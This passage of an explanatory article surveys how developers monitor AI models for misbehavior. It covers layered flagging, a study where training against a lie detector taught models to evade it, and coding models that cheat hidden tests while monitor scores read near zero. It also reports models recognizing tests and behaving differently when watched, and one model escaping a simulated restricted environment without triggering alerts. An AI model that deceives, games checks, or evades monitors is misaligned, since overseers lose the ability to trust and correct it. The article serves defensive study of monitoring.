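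### What a flag triggers

A flag can add an entry to a log, send the output to a reviewer or stop the model. If most flags are false alarms, stopping the model at every flag will interrupt a lot of good work.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that can stop an agent's conversation when it finds a possible problem. OpenAI treats a flag as a reason to review the agent's actions, not as proof that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The system runs alongside the agent, so a flag may arrive after the agent has deleted a file. OpenAI also warns that the system can miss problems and advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

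OpenAI monitors its own agents in several layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activations), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

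Layering checks can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example with 575 flags, suppose a second model reads each flagged output, confirms 90% of the real failures and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. This leaves 72 real failures and about 25 false alarms, so 74% of the remaining flags are correct.

The calculation assumes that the two layers make different mistakes. A reviewing model that treats hedges as signs of failure will confirm many of the false alarms from a hedge count. The reviewing model also can't catch failures that the first layer didn't flag. A surface marker that misses most failures is therefore a poor choice for the only first layer, though it can add outputs to the review queue with little extra compute.

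### Training with a lie detector

A developer can also use flags to decide which outputs training should reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether this makes a model more honest or better at avoiding detection.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. A reply counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background information. In one example, a fault has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

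The experiment simulates a company with two groups of raters. Low-cost raters prefer lies because they don't recognize them, while high-cost raters recognize and reject them. To save money, the company sends a reply to the high-cost raters only if a lie detector flags it. The detector is a simple classifier trained on 5% of the examples, and its input is the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of a reply.

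Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters with a formula that gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 point to a truthful reply and −1 to a lie the detector caught. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the simulated raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report that they prefer a detected lie to the truth 5% of the time, but the point values imply 12%.

The researchers then trained models on these preferences with two methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an online method, meaning the model writes new replies during training. A reward model scores several of these replies to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model only on the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset.

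The outcome depended on the detector's true positive rate and on the training method. These are three of the trained models:

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector's true positive rate fell below about 0.7. Below that rate, models deceived on most questions, usually more than 85% of them. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

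GRPO models lied often even though the detector caught more than half of the lies in the dataset, and the point values alone don't explain this. If the detector catches a lie with probability *t*, the lie scores 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*, on average. A truthful reply scores 1, so a lie scores higher on average only if *t* is below one-third. The GRPO models must have learned to favor lies that the detector was unlikely to catch. Cundy and Gleave did find that these models evaded the training detector with very high probability.

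The paper attributes the difference between the methods to the feedback each provides. GRPO scores several of the model's own replies to the same question, so the model can learn which kinds of lies succeed. DPO provides one pair of replies per question, which makes that pattern harder to learn. The DPO models seem mainly to have copied how often raters preferred lies. At a true positive rate of 82%, the paper's figures imply that raters preferred the lie in about 17% of pairs, close to the 15% of replies that were deceptive after training.

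β, which limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, also affected honesty. When the detector's true positive rate was about 0.7, GRPO models gave undetected deceptive replies about 90% of the time with β below 0.05, but deception approached zero as β increased. At a true positive rate of about 0.9, β made much less difference. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same true positive rate, so improving the reward model doesn't remove the need for a good detector.

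The detector was still partly useful after training. Nearly all replies from the most deceptive model in the table scored below the cutoff used in training, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower cutoff would have caught many of these lies but caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, a method that doesn't let the model explore, a strong limit on drift, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. The 0.7 boundary probably won't apply everywhere, because the study used one dataset and small models whose developers had already trained them to be honest. GPT-4o judged whether replies were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so low deception rates such as 8% are especially uncertain.

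The detector in this study reads activations rather than counting features of style, although its output depends partly on a reply's wording. The researchers always ran it on the original model's activations, so the model in training could evade it only by changing its text. A surface marker also depends entirely on the text, and a model can usually change a count of words or hedges more easily than a classifier's score for the whole reply.

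A weak marker would also have to flag many truthful replies to reach a true positive rate of 0.7. Under the bell-curve assumption, a marker with an AUROC of 0.70 would flag 41% of them. A developer who uses such a marker with GRPO in a similar setting can therefore reasonably expect evasion. Cundy and Gleave didn't test a marker this weak, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Falling scores and falling failure rates

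Suppose a monitor's correct flags fall from 80 to 20 per 10,000 outputs during training. This drop alone doesn't show whether the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.25% or the monitor's true positive rate fell from 80% to 20%.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, October 2026) found this ambiguity in models trained to write code. Zhou and Tao rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for programs that passed one visible test, then ran hidden tests to see whether the programs worked. They counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

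Two of their monitors cut the reasoning trace short and forced an answer, as Scalena and colleagues did, to measure how early the model had settled on its final program. Settling early was a moderately good sign of cheating in a model trained without a monitor, with AUROCs of 0.75 for the monitor that cut the trace at five points and 0.73 for the one that cut it once.

Zhou and Tao then penalized early commitment during training. They trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed, and examined 128 outputs from each:

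| Monitor | Median score | Cheating | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Five cuts, seed 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts, seed 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five cuts, seed 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One cut, seed 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut, seed 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| One cut, seed 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

All six monitored models had a median score of zero, but their cheating rates ranged from 9% to 94%. The average score could be even more misleading. With the one-cut monitor, a developer who kept the model with the lowest average would have chosen the one that cheated most. That model cheated 93% of the time and averaged 0.02, while the other two averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

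An activation probe failed for a different reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it on activations from the end of the program, but during training it read a later position in the text, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three models trained with it ended up cheating at least 95% of the time. Testing a monitor on a few known failures before training, in the exact setup training will use, could reveal this kind of fault.

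Zhou and Tao acknowledge that the training setup made low scores easy to reach. Three runs per monitor are also too few to estimate how often cheating becomes the main behavior. Still, models with the same low score can behave very differently, and only the hidden tests separated those that mostly cheated from the others.

The problem also affects monitors that read the model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues found in a 2025 study, cited by Zhou and Tao, that penalizing what such a monitor flags can hide misbehavior without ending it. Keeping flags out of the reward reduces this risk, but choosing between trained models by their flag rates still applies some optimization pressure.

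### Statements about being tested

Reasoning models sometimes write that they may be in a test. A program can count these statements. Unlike markers of error or deception, they are a sign that the model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, even if the output is good.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested seems to affect its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Awareness of testing rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. A model may therefore do well on a test partly because it recognizes the test.

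The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found much higher rates in pre-release tests of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes changed their behavior depending on whether they were being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

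The statement appears in 96% of outputs, which is too often to help identify the bad ones within the test. If 10% of the outputs were failures and every failure contained the statement, its AUROC would still be only 0.52, because nearly all the successes would contain it too. The high rate is more useful as a reason to doubt that the test as a whole represents ordinary use.

A marker's rate can also change because style changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that comments about being tested were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

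A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it took the situation as real.

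If developers trained a model to stop mentioning tests, it could mention them less often but still recognize them. Comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in real work is more informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits with monitoring of training and internal use.

### Retesting a marker

A retest, like the original test, starts with outcome labels that don't depend on the marker. The labels must also cover unflagged outputs, or the test can't measure missed failures. In the example with a 1% failure rate, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged outputs are failures, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about one failure.

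Running the monitor on known failures takes less work and gives an estimate of how many it misses. AISI did this with a monitor for cheating in its own tests, using examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, after revising the monitor several times to reduce false positives. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The uncertainty in the estimate depends on the number of examples. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 known failures, the 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from about 67% to 89%.

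Known failures may be easier to detect than those nobody has noticed, so the collection needs new examples from real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond. Internal trials can reveal others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use of a long-running model had exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

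The developer should also keep at least one marker out of the reward, the preference labels and the choice of which model to release. This marker should measure something different from the ones used in training. If training penalizes long answers, for example, the number of sentences will probably fall too, so counting sentences would add little as a separate check.

After each model update, the developer should repeat the whole measurement on new outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the ability to detect misbehavior from reasoning traces may be fragile under new training methods, new data or larger scale. To make changes easier to track, OpenAI has released some of its tests of this ability and added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, to those models' system cards.

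Old measurements are not enough, because recent models may be harder to monitor. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's concern about a decrease in monitors' ability to detect misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report behind the December post, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

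One AISI experiment, described by 凤凰网科技, measured how often models escaped a simulated restricted environment without triggering an alert. The monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, which may differ from the released model. Even so, a developer who relied on the earlier models' results would have badly underestimated how much the monitor missed.

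The retest should report the true and false positive rates at the old threshold, and the AUROC pooled across tasks and within each task. If the marker still ranks failures above successes, a new threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the developer should stop using the marker.
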